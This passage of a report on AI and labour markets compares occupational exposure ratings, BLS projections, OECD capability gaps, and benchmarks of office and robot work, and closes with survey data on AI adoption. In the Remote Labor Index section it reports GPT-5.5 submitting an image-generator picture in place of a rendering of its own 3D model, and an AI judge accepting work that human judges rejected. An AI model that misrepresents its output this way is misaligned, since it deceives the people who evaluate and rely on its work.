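The ratings by Eloundou and colleagues matched Baldwin's expectation about offices. Richmond (2026) uses them in *The AI jobs transition framework*, an OpenAI report, to rank 22 groups of occupations by the share of working time that language models could affect. Business and financial work comes first, followed by computing, management, and office and administrative support. Construction and the cleaning and upkeep of buildings come last. *Mapping AI's Labor Impact*, which uses language models to rate tasks, finds clerical work most exposed. According to *Workers' exposure to AI*, a research brief, older measures tended to give high ratings to routine, lower-paid jobs, while newer ones give them to knowledge work.

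Much of the change comes from what the ratings cover. Ratings of language models measure what software can do with text and data, so bricklaying scores low regardless of progress in robotics. *The Iceberg Index* (Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) has the same restriction. It matches more than 13,000 AI tools with the skills used in 923 occupations, and adds up the wages paid for skills that the tools can perform. Computing and technology jobs, where AI use is most visible, account for 2.2 per cent of wage value. Adding administrative, financial and professional work raises the figure to 11.7 per cent. The index can show that exposure extends well beyond technology companies, but because it leaves out robots, it can't show that offices are more exposed than farms.

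The index also counts a skill if a tool exists that a language model could use for the relevant tasks, even if AI has shown the ability in only one context. Chopra and colleagues therefore describe the result as a maximum and do not use it to predict job losses.

### The Bureau of Labor Statistics categories

In August 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics began grouping occupations by their exposure to AI. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* combines five measures by outside researchers, three of them theoretical. The first of these, by Felten, Raj and Seamans, uses a survey that asked whether ten AI applications were related to the abilities that jobs require. The second is the six-score set from Eloundou and colleagues, and the third, by Eisfeldt and colleagues, applies almost the same scheme with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the rater. The other two measures, from Anthropic and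 Microsoft, match people's requests to Claude and Copilot with the tasks of each occupation. Microsoft's measure, described in *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe, Wang and colleagues, 2025), gives its highest scores to computing, office support and sales.

The five measures use different units, so the Bureau converts each score into a rank between 0 and 1, the proportion of occupations that score lower. It then takes each occupation's median rank on the three theoretical measures and its median rank on the two usage measures. An occupation that ranks at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 on the theoretical measures and at 0.8 and 0.4 on the usage measures has medians of 0.7 and 0.6. A clustering algorithm groups the 831 occupations by how similar their pairs of medians are, into low, moderate, high and very high exposure. Some sources did not cover every occupation, so the Bureau estimated 211 of the 4,155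 scores.

Converting scores to ranks discards information about how exposed each occupation is in absolute terms. "Low" means only that an occupation is less exposed than others. If AI became twice as useful in every occupation, no occupation's rank would change. TechInformed reports 206 occupations in the top category, about a quarter of the list.

The Bureau published the categories together with its employment projections for 2025 to 2035, and occupations with similar exposure can have very different projections. Web developers and customer service representatives both have very high exposure, but the Bureau expects web developers' jobs to grow by almost 4 per cent and customer service jobs to fall by 5 per cent. It expects office and administrative support to lose 752,100 jobs, a fall of 4.0 per cent and the largest for any group. It expects computer and mathematical occupations, which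 are at least as exposed, to grow by 7.3 per cent, partly because companies need people to build AI systems. Education also seems to separate the exposed jobs that grow from those that shrink. According to the Upjohn Institute's *Horrigan returns to BLS to present AI and future of work research* (2026), the previous projections, for 2024 to 2034, show employment growing at every level of exposure. Among the most exposed jobs, those that need a degree are projected to grow by 7.2 per cent and the others to shrink.

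Across the 22 occupation groups, OpenAI's exposure ranking and the Bureau's projected growth have a rank correlation of only about 0.1, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical order. This is weak evidence about AI, because the projections assume that technology will advance at its historical pace. The Bureau explains that faster productivity growth would change its employment figures only if the growth differed between industries, and it has no data on how AI's effect will differ between them. The sector models of Ngai and Pissarides and of Liu also need differences in productivity growth as inputs.

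The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* explains that staff use exposure estimates to decide which jobs to research, then make conservative changes by hand where the evidence is convincing. Most of these changes are in computing, media and design, law, and business and office work, which are almost entirely tertiary. Older technology also affects the projections. TechInformed reports that the Bureau expects telephone operators' jobs to fall by nearly 28 per cent, which it attributes to automated phone systems. Jobs for word processors and typists are projected to fall by 34 per cent.

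Early employment data loosely fit the Bureau's choice of jobs. Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026) reports that employment in 18 occupations the Bureau had flagged fell by 0.2 per cent in the year to May 2025, while total employment rose by 0.8 per cent.

### A rating that includes robots

The OECD published a rating in 2026 that covers physical as well as mental work. It builds on the OECD's five-level scales of AI ability, which place current systems at level 2 or 3 and define level 5 as full human equivalence. *The OECD AI exposure measure* compares AI's current levels with what each occupation requires in nine cognitive, social and physical domains. The difference is the capability gap, and a smaller gap means greater exposure. The next table shows the gaps reported in InvestmentNews' *OECD maps AI's biggest job risks* (2026) beside OpenAI's ranking and the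 Bureau's projections.

| Occupation group | OECD capability gap | Place in OpenAI's exposure ranking (of 22) | Projected change in US jobs, 2025–35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | 0.8 | 4 | −4.0% |
| Production (factory work) | 2.0 | 15 | −0.4% |
| Food preparation and serving | 2.5 | 17 | +4.4% |
| Sales | 2.6 | 9 | −1.4% |
| Legal | 5.8 | 6 | +2.9% |
| Education and library | 5.8 | 10 | +1.4% |
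| Community and social service | 6.4 | 12 | +7.4% |

Both ratings put office support near the top, but they disagree sharply about factory workers and lawyers. They differ on factory workers partly because the OECD counts machine vision and robots' physical manipulation, which the task ratings leave out. They probably differ on lawyers because they measure different things. Eloundou and colleagues rate whether AI could halve the time a task takes, and much of a lawyer's work is reading and drafting. The OECD measures how far AI is from being able to do everything the job requires, including judgement and responsibility for the outcome. AI could therefore speed up much of a lawyer's work while lawyers remain hard to replace.

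The OECD's version is better suited to forecasting displacement, and the seven groups with the smaller gaps do tend to have weaker projected growth. But seven groups is a small sample, and the projections largely extend past trends, in which factory and clerical jobs were already declining.

### OpenAI's three questions

In a report for OpenAI, Richmond tries to move from measuring exposure toward forecasting employment by sorting 921 American occupations with three questions. The first is whether AI can do much of the work. If it can't, the occupation goes into a group with less immediate change. The second is whether AI would reduce the number of workers needed. Occupations where cheaper output would attract enough new customers go into a group that may grow. The third, for the remaining occupations, is whether the work still needs a person.

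| Group | Share of US jobs | Average share of working time exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Less immediate change | 46% | 27.4% |
| May grow with AI | 12% | 72.4% |
| Will reorganise, with workers still necessary | 24% | 67.1% |
| Higher automation risk | 18% | 90.0% |

A person may be necessary for physical reasons, because the law requires someone accountable, or because the service depends on a relationship. Court reporters rank among the five most exposed occupations on some measures, yet in most American jurisdictions a person must certify the transcript. Richmond does not count a general preference for dealing with people, such as a caller's wish to avoid a chatbot, as making a person necessary. This differs from Imas's relational sector, where customers' preferences decide which jobs survive.

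The second question depends on how much more customers buy when the price falls, the same mechanism as the price effect between sectors. Suppose software cuts the labour needed for each unit by 10 per cent and the price falls by 10 per cent. With a price elasticity of −1.5, customers buy 15 per cent more and employment rises by 3.5 per cent (0.9 × 1.15 = 1.035). With an elasticity of −0.3, they buy 3 per cent more and employment falls by about 7 per cent. Richmond finds almost no correlation between an occupation's elasticity and its exposure, which helps explain why exposed occupations can have such different prospects.

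The elasticities are the weakest part of the framework. Richmond asked an OpenAI language model to estimate them from job descriptions, and calls the results rough indicators. Richmond considers the estimates broadly consistent with published research, but those for teachers, between −0.3 and −0.45, are only about half as large as the −0.72 found in a study of teachers in Wisconsin. The group sizes also depend on a country's mix of occupations. When OpenAI applied the framework to the European Union, it found a smaller share of employment in the group most open to automation than in the United States.

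### How much the sector explains

If the three-sector model could forecast exposure, people's scores would be similar within each sector and differ between sectors. To test this, researchers can split the variance of the scores (the average squared distance from the mean) into a part between sectors and a part within them.

Suppose 20 per cent of workers are in goods and all score 0.2. The other 80 per cent are in services, where half score 0.7 and half score 0.1. The average score is 0.4 in services and 0.36 in the whole economy.

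- **Total variance:** 0.2 × (0.2 − 0.36)² + 0.4 × (0.7 − 0.36)² + 0.4 × (0.1 − 0.36)² = 0.0784
- **Variance between sectors:** 0.2 × (0.2 − 0.36)² + 0.8 × (0.4 − 0.36)² = 0.0064

Sector accounts for about 8 per cent of the variance in exposure (0.0064 / 0.0784). Service workers are twice as exposed as goods workers on average, but this is a poor guide to any one service worker, who scores either far above or far below the service average.

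OpenAI's ranking of 22 occupation groups by exposure to AI allows a rough version of the same calculation with real ratings. The 13 most exposed groups are all service occupations, including finance and policing. So are five of the six least exposed, including food service, care and cleaning. Dividing the groups into goods (farming, factory and construction occupations) and services (everything else) accounts for about 13 per cent of the variance in rank, or roughly 20 per cent if transport counts as goods.

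These figures probably overstate how much a sector explains. They count every group equally and ignore differences between occupations within each group. They also sort people by occupation, whereas the three-sector model sorts them by industry. If workers were counted by industry, a car maker's accountants and programmers would raise the goods sector's average and narrow the difference from services.

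The Bureau of Labor Statistics' employment projections allow a similar test because they cover industries. The Bureau projects that between 2025 and 2035 wage and salary jobs will grow by 1.5 per cent in agriculture, by about 2.5 per cent in mining, manufacturing, building and utilities taken together, and by almost 4 per cent in services. The reallocation claim predicts that order. But within services, private healthcare grows by 9.5 per cent and professional, scientific and technical services by 8.6, while retail shrinks by 0.2 per cent and federal government by 3.4. The three sectors account for only about 2 per cent of the employment-weighted variance in projected growth across the Bureau's 21 industries. The three-way division does worse here than in the exposure ranking, mostly because services contain both the industry with the most new jobs and the one with the most losses.

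### What the scores leave out

No exposure score accounts for cost, so a task can be fully exposed and still be done by a person because the machine costs more. *Workers' exposure to AI* notes that exposure measures cover what is technically possible, not whether it would be profitable.

The scores also add up tasks as though each were independent. The Bureau lists this among the limits of all five of its sources, none of which considers bottlenecks. A claims handler may score 50 per cent because simple claims are exposed and disputed ones are not, or because half the work on every claim is exposed. An insurer can hand over half the work at once in the first situation, but in the second it may have to keep all its handlers until a machine can finish a claim.

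Adoption depends on factors outside the occupation. An exposure score from the 1910s would have correctly indicated that dial equipment could replace most telephone operators in large cities, but not that the changeover would last until 1978. Anthropic's and Microsoft's measures come closer to measuring adoption, but the Bureau warns that they may reflect early users of particular products. They also don't show whether the people asking for help with a task work in the occupation that researchers match it to.

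Each rating reflects the AI of a particular year and can go out of date. The Bureau's theoretical measures assume systems no later than mid-2023, and most of its sources leave out image and video generation. Richmond notes that the original scheme rated two of a software developer's tasks, training users and meeting managers, as less exposed, but AI can now do both in some formats.

The next large revision to the ratings may be for physical work. Nordqvist (2026), in *Why hands-on jobs remain less exposed to AI*, points out that plumbers rank near the bottom of several ratings, and expects software to take over the paperwork and planning in such trades long before robots take over the manual work. For mental work, the OECD has estimated that if AI's cognitive abilities rose by one level on its scales, high exposure would extend beyond clerical jobs to computing, business and finance, and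 parts of management and science.

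## Controlled tests of what learned systems can do

A controlled test measures how often an AI system succeeds at the work itself, whereas an exposure rating records someone's judgement of what AI could do. In these tests, learned systems do best at writing software and badly at handling soft or slippery objects, which does not match the three-sector order of farm, factory, then office. In November 2026 the best of them could fit a part onto a cart in a simulated factory, but none could get a single item of laundry into a simulated washing machine. The way these systems learn helps explain this order.

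### What makes a task learnable

A learned system can improve by adjusting itself until its output resembles what people did in the same situation. It can also improve through reinforcement learning, in which it makes many attempts and adjusts towards the ones that scored well. Five conditions largely determine how easy this is.

Recorded examples help most at the start. Developers trained language models mostly on text that people had already written for other purposes, but nobody had recorded how hard fruit pickers squeeze a strawberry. Robot developers usually have to record their own examples, for instance by having a person steer a robot by remote control through a task hundreds of times.

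Automatic checking can make up for a shortage of examples. If a computer can tell whether an attempt succeeded, a system can make millions of attempts and learn from the good ones. The developer can have only a few thousand attempts judged if each one takes an expert an hour.

When a task's inputs and outputs are digital, a system can make thousands of attempts at once, faster than real time. Physical attempts run in real time and can use up the object being handled, such as a strawberry. Simulation avoids these limits more easily for rigid objects than for cloth, fruit or skin.

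Task length matters because errors accumulate. If each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time and one bad step spoils the result, a ten-step task succeeds 90 per cent of the time and a hundred-step task only 37 per cent. A system that notices and repairs its own mistakes avoids this build-up, so length does the most harm where checking is also difficult.

The more harm an error does, the higher the success rate users require. A fruit grower can accept a robot that drops one berry in 25, but a hospital could not use a robot that dropped patients at that rate.

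The next table applies the five conditions to four tasks. It gives the sector of each task's usual employer, since a programmer at a car maker counts as a secondary-sector worker.

| | Writing code | Reviewing a contract | Picking fruit | Bathing a patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark's sector | Tertiary | Tertiary | Primary | Tertiary |
| Recorded examples | Huge public archives | Many contracts, but few records of why a lawyer objected to a clause | Few recordings of grip and movement | Almost none, partly for privacy |
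| Cheap check | Yes, tests run in seconds | No, a lawyer has to read it, and some flaws appear only in a dispute | Yes, a camera can see whether the fruit is whole and in the tray | Only in part, since comfort and dignity are hard to measure |
| Digital | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Length | Minutes to weeks | Hours | Seconds per fruit | About half an hour |
| Cost of an error | Low before release | Sometimes very high | One fruit | Injury |

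Writing code meets almost every condition. Contract review is nearly as digital but much harder to check. Fruit picking ranks behind both because it is physical, but the task is short and a failure does little harm. Bathing a patient meets almost none of the conditions. The expected order is therefore code, contract review, fruit picking and bathing, which in Clark's sectors is tertiary, tertiary, primary, tertiary. The conditions are a rough guide because nobody has measured how much weight each one deserves. They also cover only whether a system can learn the task. Whether an employer then uses it depends on what the machine costs compared with a worker.

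### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec described part of this pattern in *Mind Children* (1988). He observed that programmers could fairly easily get a computer to play draughts or take an intelligence test as well as an adult, but could hardly give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This observation, now known as Moravec's paradox, nearly reverses the resistance claim, because it implies that cleaners, builders and fruit pickers would keep their tasks longer than accountants.

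Moravec's explanation was that natural selection has been improving sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so people do these things extremely well and without noticing the effort. Abstract reasoning is, by his estimate, perhaps less than 100,000 years old. People find it hard because they are not very good at it, and machines can match them sooner. How hard a task feels to a person is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine.

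The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan has objected that nobody established the paradox by testing a representative set of tasks. Researchers pay attention to tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines, or the reverse. They have little reason to write about tasks that are easy or impossible for both, so the paradox may partly reflect which tasks get discussed.

The evolutionary explanation also fits recent history poorly. Recognising faces is an ancient skill, yet machines learned it in the 2010s, well before they could write a competent legal memo. They learned it because the internet held millions of labelled photographs, which met the condition about examples. Ma's *Transforming the Future of AI and Robotics with Multimodal LLMs* gives the common textbook version, in which high-level reasoning needs very little computation and sensorimotor skill needs a lot. That was true of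 draughts programs, but it is an odd description of systems that now spend hours of computing on a single design project.

Robots have also improved faster than the paradox would suggest. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of household challenges recalls choosing tasks that he thought would defeat robots relying on cameras and simple grippers. He assumed that inserting a key and spreading peanut butter would require a sense of force. The robotics company Physical Intelligence taught its robots both tasks from demonstrations alone, without force sensors, and he concluded that he had "wildly underestimated" what was possible. The tasks had been hard largely for lack of recorded examples, which the company could produce.

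### Missing experience

Michael Wong, an economist at the University of Hong Kong, argues in *The Skill Content of AI* (2026) that some of the examples AI would need to learn from can never exist. An AI system learns from records, and records leave out what it is like to be in a situation. A teacher notices when a pupil has stopped listening, and a nurse hears that a patient's "I'm fine" is not true. Any notes they write afterwards record what they concluded, not the signal they responded to. Wong calls the ability to respond to such signals first-personal skill, and sets AI's supply of it at zero, however cheap computing becomes.

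In his model, whether this protects a worker depends on how the two kinds of skill combine within a task. Suppose a task gives equal weight to skill learned from records and first-personal skill, and a person with one unit of each produces one unit of output. If the elasticity of substitution between the two skills is 2, an AI with one unit of recorded skill and no first-personal skill produces a quarter as much, so it replaces the person once it costs less than a quarter as much. Wong's example is customer service, where a correct answer makes up for a lack of empathy. If the elasticity is 0.5, the same AI produces nothing. His example is telling a patient about a cancer diagnosis, which needs both medical knowledge and the ability to read the patient's reaction. In the model, tasks of this second kind stay with humans permanently.

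The result is permanent only because the model gives AI zero first-personal skill, so AI can't take the task however little it costs. If AI had even 0.05 units of that skill, its output at an elasticity of 0.5 could rise as high as 0.1 as its recorded skill improved. Under the model's cost rule, AI would then take the task if it cost less than a tenth as much as a person.

Some evidence suggests that the zero is too strict, at least for manual skill. Wong counts a surgeon's sense of touch and a craftsman's feel for materials as first-personal, but robots have learned a modest example of such feel, spreading peanut butter, from demonstrations. His premise that training data consist almost entirely of text fits chatbots better than robots, which can record the results of their own movements. None of this shows that a machine can read a frightened patient, and that part of the argument remains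 largely untested.

Wong's main experimental evidence is weaker than it looks. In a 2023 study, consultants at Boston Consulting Group did 18 tasks well with GPT-4's help, but were 19 percentage points less likely to get another task right than colleagues who worked without it. That task combined company data with interviews, and Wong attributes the failure to context that a system trained on text cannot reconstruct. But the consultants without GPT-4 did better using only the same data and written interview notes, which points to a weakness in GPT-4's reasoning or in how people relied on it.

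Wong also argues that standard tests cannot cover the tasks that AI cannot do, because a test needs a correct answer fixed in advance and first-personal work has none. If so, no test result could count against his view. If AI passed a test, Wong could say that the task had not needed much first-personal skill, much as Fourastié moved a job to the secondary sector once machines could do it.

His occupational data avoid this problem because they come with a fixed list. Wong scored 746 American occupations on ten items such as caring for others and negotiating. Scores on this index have a correlation of 0.40 with the exposure ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, but the correlation falls to 0.06 once he allows for how much complex thinking each job requires. The exposure rating therefore puts registered nurses and primary teachers in the same high range as office clerks and paralegals, although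 nurses and teachers do far more relational work. Frey and Osborne's older score, which treated social skill as an obstacle to automation, separates the two pairs. Wong's theory makes the testable prediction that clerks and paralegals will lose their tasks while nurses and teachers keep the core of theirs.

### Tests of office work

GDPval, by Patwardhan and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI, is the test that comes closest to sampling the whole economy. It covers 44 well-paid occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 per cent of American output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as a legal brief or an engineering drawing. Other professionals compared the AI's version with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. In the original paper the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert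 in about 48 per cent of comparisons. OpenAI reported 83 per cent for GPT-5.4 in March 2026, but published no GDPval result for its later GPT-6 Astra, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026).

GDPval covers only occupations whose work is mostly digital, so it includes manufacturing's engineers, buyers and supervisors but not its assemblers. It leaves out farming and construction because their shares of output are too small, so it doesn't test the sectors as a whole. The scores show that AI can do much of the desk work in several sectors, including the secondary one, but they can't show whether AI will automate desk work before manual work.

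In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed GDPval and two similar tests for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. They expect better scores to go with greater usefulness, but think the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could do a whole profession from start to finish.

The Remote Labor Index is a harder test. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, in 23 fields including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* puts the total at over 6,000 hours of work, worth more than $140,000. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and human judges decide whether its result is at least as good as the professional's. When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects.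 Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, or about 38 projects. The first published figure was 16.1 per cent because American export controls had interrupted the test after 218 projects, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026).

Each Fable 5 attempt had a budget of up to $150. If every attempt had reached that limit, an accepted project would have cost about $950, while the freelancers earned about $600 per project on average. Most attempts probably cost less, but someone would also have to find the one good result among the five bad ones.

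Checking such work is difficult. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to replace its human judges and calibrated it on older models. The AI judge accepted 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted 6.25 per cent. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator instead of a view of its own crude 3D model. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program, which is the kind of computer work that agents still do badly. AI systems have trouble both learning and marking tasks whose results are hard to check.

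The index also complicates the condition about length. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures ability in software work by task length. It gives a model tasks that took skilled people from seconds to many hours, and finds the length at which the model succeeds half the time. In 2025 METR reported that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In February 2026 it estimated about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but the range was 6 to 98 hours because METR had few tasks that long. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described these abilities as "getting harder to measure".

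On the Remote Labor Index, by contrast, success does not fall as projects get longer. Agents finish some coding and digital art in minutes that would take a professional hours, yet fail to transcribe music that a musician could write down quickly. The time a person needs is therefore a poor measure of difficulty for mixed work, though it is a good one for software. Difficulty probably depends on how many steps the system must take without finding out whether they worked. Test suites reduce that number in programming, but musical transcription has nothing similar.

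Tests on ordinary office tasks gave similar results. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models tasks from their own workplace, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and marked the results as they would a colleague's. The best two models earned 65 per cent of the marks on average. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with six newer models, and none met the standard expected of an employee. Both tests covered only one workplace, a research group whose tasks are probably harder than average.

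Scores for operating a computer are higher. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of everyday computer work, and took about 40 minutes per task. An earlier model scored 65.7 per cent and took about 75 minutes.

Tests also reflect where developers expect to make money. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, reject sampling tasks by share of output or by occupation. They instead test chip design, law, finance, software and seven other fields where they expect AI to earn the most, and deliberately leave out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scores 12 per cent. If developers train their systems on the same fields, the order of automation will depend partly on expected earnings, and a field could be automated sooner without becoming any easier to learn.

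### Tests of physical work

Robots used to run on specialised software, but general-purpose language models can now control them by writing code. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) tests models on a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and two three-fingered hands. For each of ten tasks, a model practises in five scenes, keeps only its own notes and code, and then tries the task in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, and Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43.

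Success rates vary widely by task. The next table adds results for Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5, a model built for robots, from 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) and from the car-parts trial described below.

| Task | Robot | Success | Clark's sector for similar paid work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting a part onto a cart on a conveyor | Simulated humanoid | 10 of 10 for the best model | Secondary |
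| Sorting metal brackets for a car line | Real humanoid | 96% | Secondary |
| Closing the lid of a toolbox | Real robot | 93% (previous model 0%) | Any |
| Taking a mug off its hook and putting it on a table | Real robot | 75% (previous model 29%) | Tertiary |
| Sweeping rubbish into a dustpan | Real robot | 52% (previous model 0%) | Tertiary |
| Putting a dish in a dishwasher | Simulated humanoid | 5 of 90 for all models together | Tertiary |
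| Putting laundry in a washing machine | Simulated humanoid | None | Tertiary |

These results resemble a sector order, with factory work ahead of domestic service. The difference comes from the objects and the setting. Brackets are rigid and identical and arrive in the same place, while laundry is soft and lies differently each time. But the same robot that sorts brackets could sort parcels in a depot, which belongs to the tertiary sector. Testers may also have picked easier factory tasks than household ones.

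The 96 per cent success rate comes from a trial that Google DeepMind ran with Mercedes-Benz and the robot maker Apptronik on production lines in Hungary and Germany. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) reports that one model tracked the overall job while another controlled the arms and hands. The humanoids picked loose brackets out of bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that the company did not disclose how many attempts it counted, how long they took or how fast the line was moving. At 96 per cent, a station handling a thousand brackets per shift would get 40 wrong, and one missing part can stop a car line.

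Results on real robots are improving quickly. XDOF, a robotics company, tests two-armed robots on 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), the success rate rose from 19.6 per cent for GPT-6 Astra to 41.2 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra two months later. The newer model also tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt, which no earlier model had managed in 143 attempts.

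Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they have to move a robot's joints themselves, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a controller trained in advance. A good score for walking or gripping may therefore be due in large part to the controller.

Speed and price remain serious problems. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that on one test with real robots, the best language model finishes one in ten of the hardest tasks, at about 30 minutes and $115 per completed task. If a person earning $30 an hour needed three minutes for the same task, the labour would cost $1.50. *Robot-Use Agents* attributes the delays to the time models spend thinking between commands and to slow internet connections.

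Farm and building robots face the same conditions that make laundry hard, as well as the weather. The best evidence on fruit picking comes from field trials of purpose-built machines. In a 2020 test by Xiong and colleagues, a strawberry-picking robot picked about 97 per cent of isolated berries at the first attempt, but only half of those partly hidden by other berries. Growers can improve the result by changing the plants, such as by training the fruit to hang clear of the leaves, much as factories arranged work to suit earlier machines. Building sites are harder to rearrange because they change every day as the building goes up. Bricklaying machines can place bricks along a straight wall while a mason finishes the joints and builds the corners.

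### Driving

Driving is the hardest case for both the conditions above and the three-sector model. It is physical, errors can kill, and Autor, Levy and Murnane chose it in 2003 as a typical task that computers would not take over. Yet Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, gives more than half a million rides a week, while robots still struggle to empty a laundry basket.

The other conditions favour driving. Every journey by a car with cameras and sensors produces a record, so a company can collect examples by driving. The car only has to steer, accelerate and brake, and never has to grip anything. Engineers can replay a dangerous moment in simulation thousands of times with small changes, and a computer can check whether the car would have hit something. The only disadvantage is the consequences of an error. A taxi that was right 96 per cent of the time would be useless, which explains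 much of why the work took so long.

*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (Fortune, 2026) reports the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, which found 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers would have had. Waymo chose the comparison, but it would take a large change in method to eliminate a difference of that size. The mileage is still too low to compare deaths with confidence, because at the American rate of a little over one death per 100 million miles, only about three would be expected over that distance.

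Learned systems still have trouble with unusual situations. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had driven into a section closed for construction. One had tried to get round highway patrol cars that were holding back the traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt and no cars collided. It then paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year, but its cars kept working on city streets. Recorded examples of police officers blocking a freeway are rare, though a human driver can understand what the officers want without having seen any.

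The case counts against the sequence claim, since machines took over a service before they could do much of the picking on farms or final assembly in factories. It counts less clearly against the resistance claim, because Clark classed transport as tertiary and Fuchs classed it as industry. Farming also arguably came first, since tractors could steer themselves by satellite in the early 2000s, though they followed a fixed line in an empty field and so did not need to learn.

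### The order that results

The tests suggest that learned systems become capable of software work first, followed by self-contained written and analytical desk work. Driving on mapped city streets has come next, ahead of most handling of objects. Robots are much better at repetitive handling of rigid parts than at soft, crowded or cluttered work such as handling laundry or picking strawberries. No major test covers bathing a patient.

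The sequence claim fails for learned systems, because the work they do best is mostly tertiary. Even the most generous reading of the uncertain robot results leaves farm and factory handling behind software. However, the claim concerns when machines do a substantial share of each sector's tasks, and test scores don't measure that share. Tests are also easier to build for digital work, so researchers have far better evidence about office work than farm work.

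The evidence is mixed on Fourastié's claim that machines would leave some occupations alone. GDPval includes lawyers, one of the occupations he named, and current models often match professionals at drafting. Barbers, whom he also named, appear in no comparable test, and the robot results give no reason to expect that a machine will soon cut hair safely.

### If robots improve quickly

Robots may be about to improve much faster. Playground rates robot systems by their odds of outscoring an older model, π0, on the same test. The best system's odds doubled about every five months for two years, and have doubled about every five weeks since September 2026. If the recent pace held for another year, the best system would finish about nine in ten of the hardest tasks instead of one in ten, and each task would take about three minutes and cost about $12. At the slower two-year pace, it would finish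 about a quarter. The fast projection rests on three months of data, and Playground sells evaluations of robot models, so the slower projection deserves at least as much weight. Even $12 would be eight times the cost of the worker in the example above.

Part of the gain seems to come from general progress in software. Across 21 language models, Playground found a rank correlation of 0.81 between skill at coding and skill at controlling robots. GPT-6.2 Astra does far better with robots than its coding scores would predict. Playground thinks this is because developers have begun training their models for robot use, but its data cannot confirm this. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, describes how an OpenAI employee had earlier connected GPT-6 Astra to a cheap robot arm and had it paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. The fifth attempt was very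 good. If ability carries over from code to robots, physical work may follow office work by a few years instead of a few decades.

That would shorten the delay without restoring the order from primary to secondary to tertiary. Better robot hands would probably reach factories and parcel depots at about the same time, because both handle rigid objects in a fixed place. Fruit picking and hotel laundry would come later because both involve soft things in untidy piles, and repairs inside old buildings would come later still. Each of these steps includes work from more than one sector.

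The sector order could partly return if factories and farms automated most of their handling within a few years and care work did not. The remaining human tasks would then be concentrated in the tertiary sector, as Fourastié expected. This would happen more because of the harm an error can do than because of the speed of technical progress. Waymo needed many years and millions of miles to show that its cars were safer than human drivers on city streets, and a company that wanted to bathe frail patients by machine would have to gather its safety evidence by testing on them.

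## Records of where AI and robots are used

Offices use AI more than factories, farms and building sites do, while most robots are in factories. Ranking industries by AI use therefore gives roughly the opposite order to ranking them by robot use, and neither ranking matches the three-sector model's order of farms, factories, then offices. Both rankings depend on firm size, workers' freedom to choose their own tools and the price of machines, as well as on what machines can do.

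### What workers report

The most detailed evidence on workers comes from a national online survey of Americans. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) uses it to measure the adoption of generative AI for each task. Workers give their detailed occupation, see its ten most important tasks in O*NET, and pick out the ones they regularly do and the ones they use AI for. If 80 of the 200 people who regularly prepare financial reports use AI to do so, the adoption rate for that task is 40 per cent.

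Bick and colleagues ran four survey rounds between August 2025 and May 2026, and the ranking of tasks stayed stable. People used AI in a wide range of occupations, but in most occupations and tasks fewer than half of the workers did. People with the same job often differed in whether they used it.

Adoption was highest in management and professional occupations, especially business, finance and computing, and in tasks such as analysing data and writing. It was lowest in personal services and in tasks involving manual work or direct contact with people or equipment. Some of that work concerns care or safety, where liability may discourage people from using AI.

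Exposure ratings explained between 5 and 53 per cent of the differences in adoption between occupations, and between 7 and 44 per cent of the differences between tasks, depending on the rating. Some of the largest errors were for clerical workers, who use AI much less than their high ratings suggest, perhaps because many have modest technical skills or handle data that their employer must keep private, such as customers' bank details. Occupations that use AI more than their ratings suggest tend to give workers a lot of freedom. A consultant, for example, can usually decide to try a chatbot on a report.

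### What the chat logs show

AI companies have another kind of record, because they can analyse what people type. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have all used software to match conversations with O*NET tasks.

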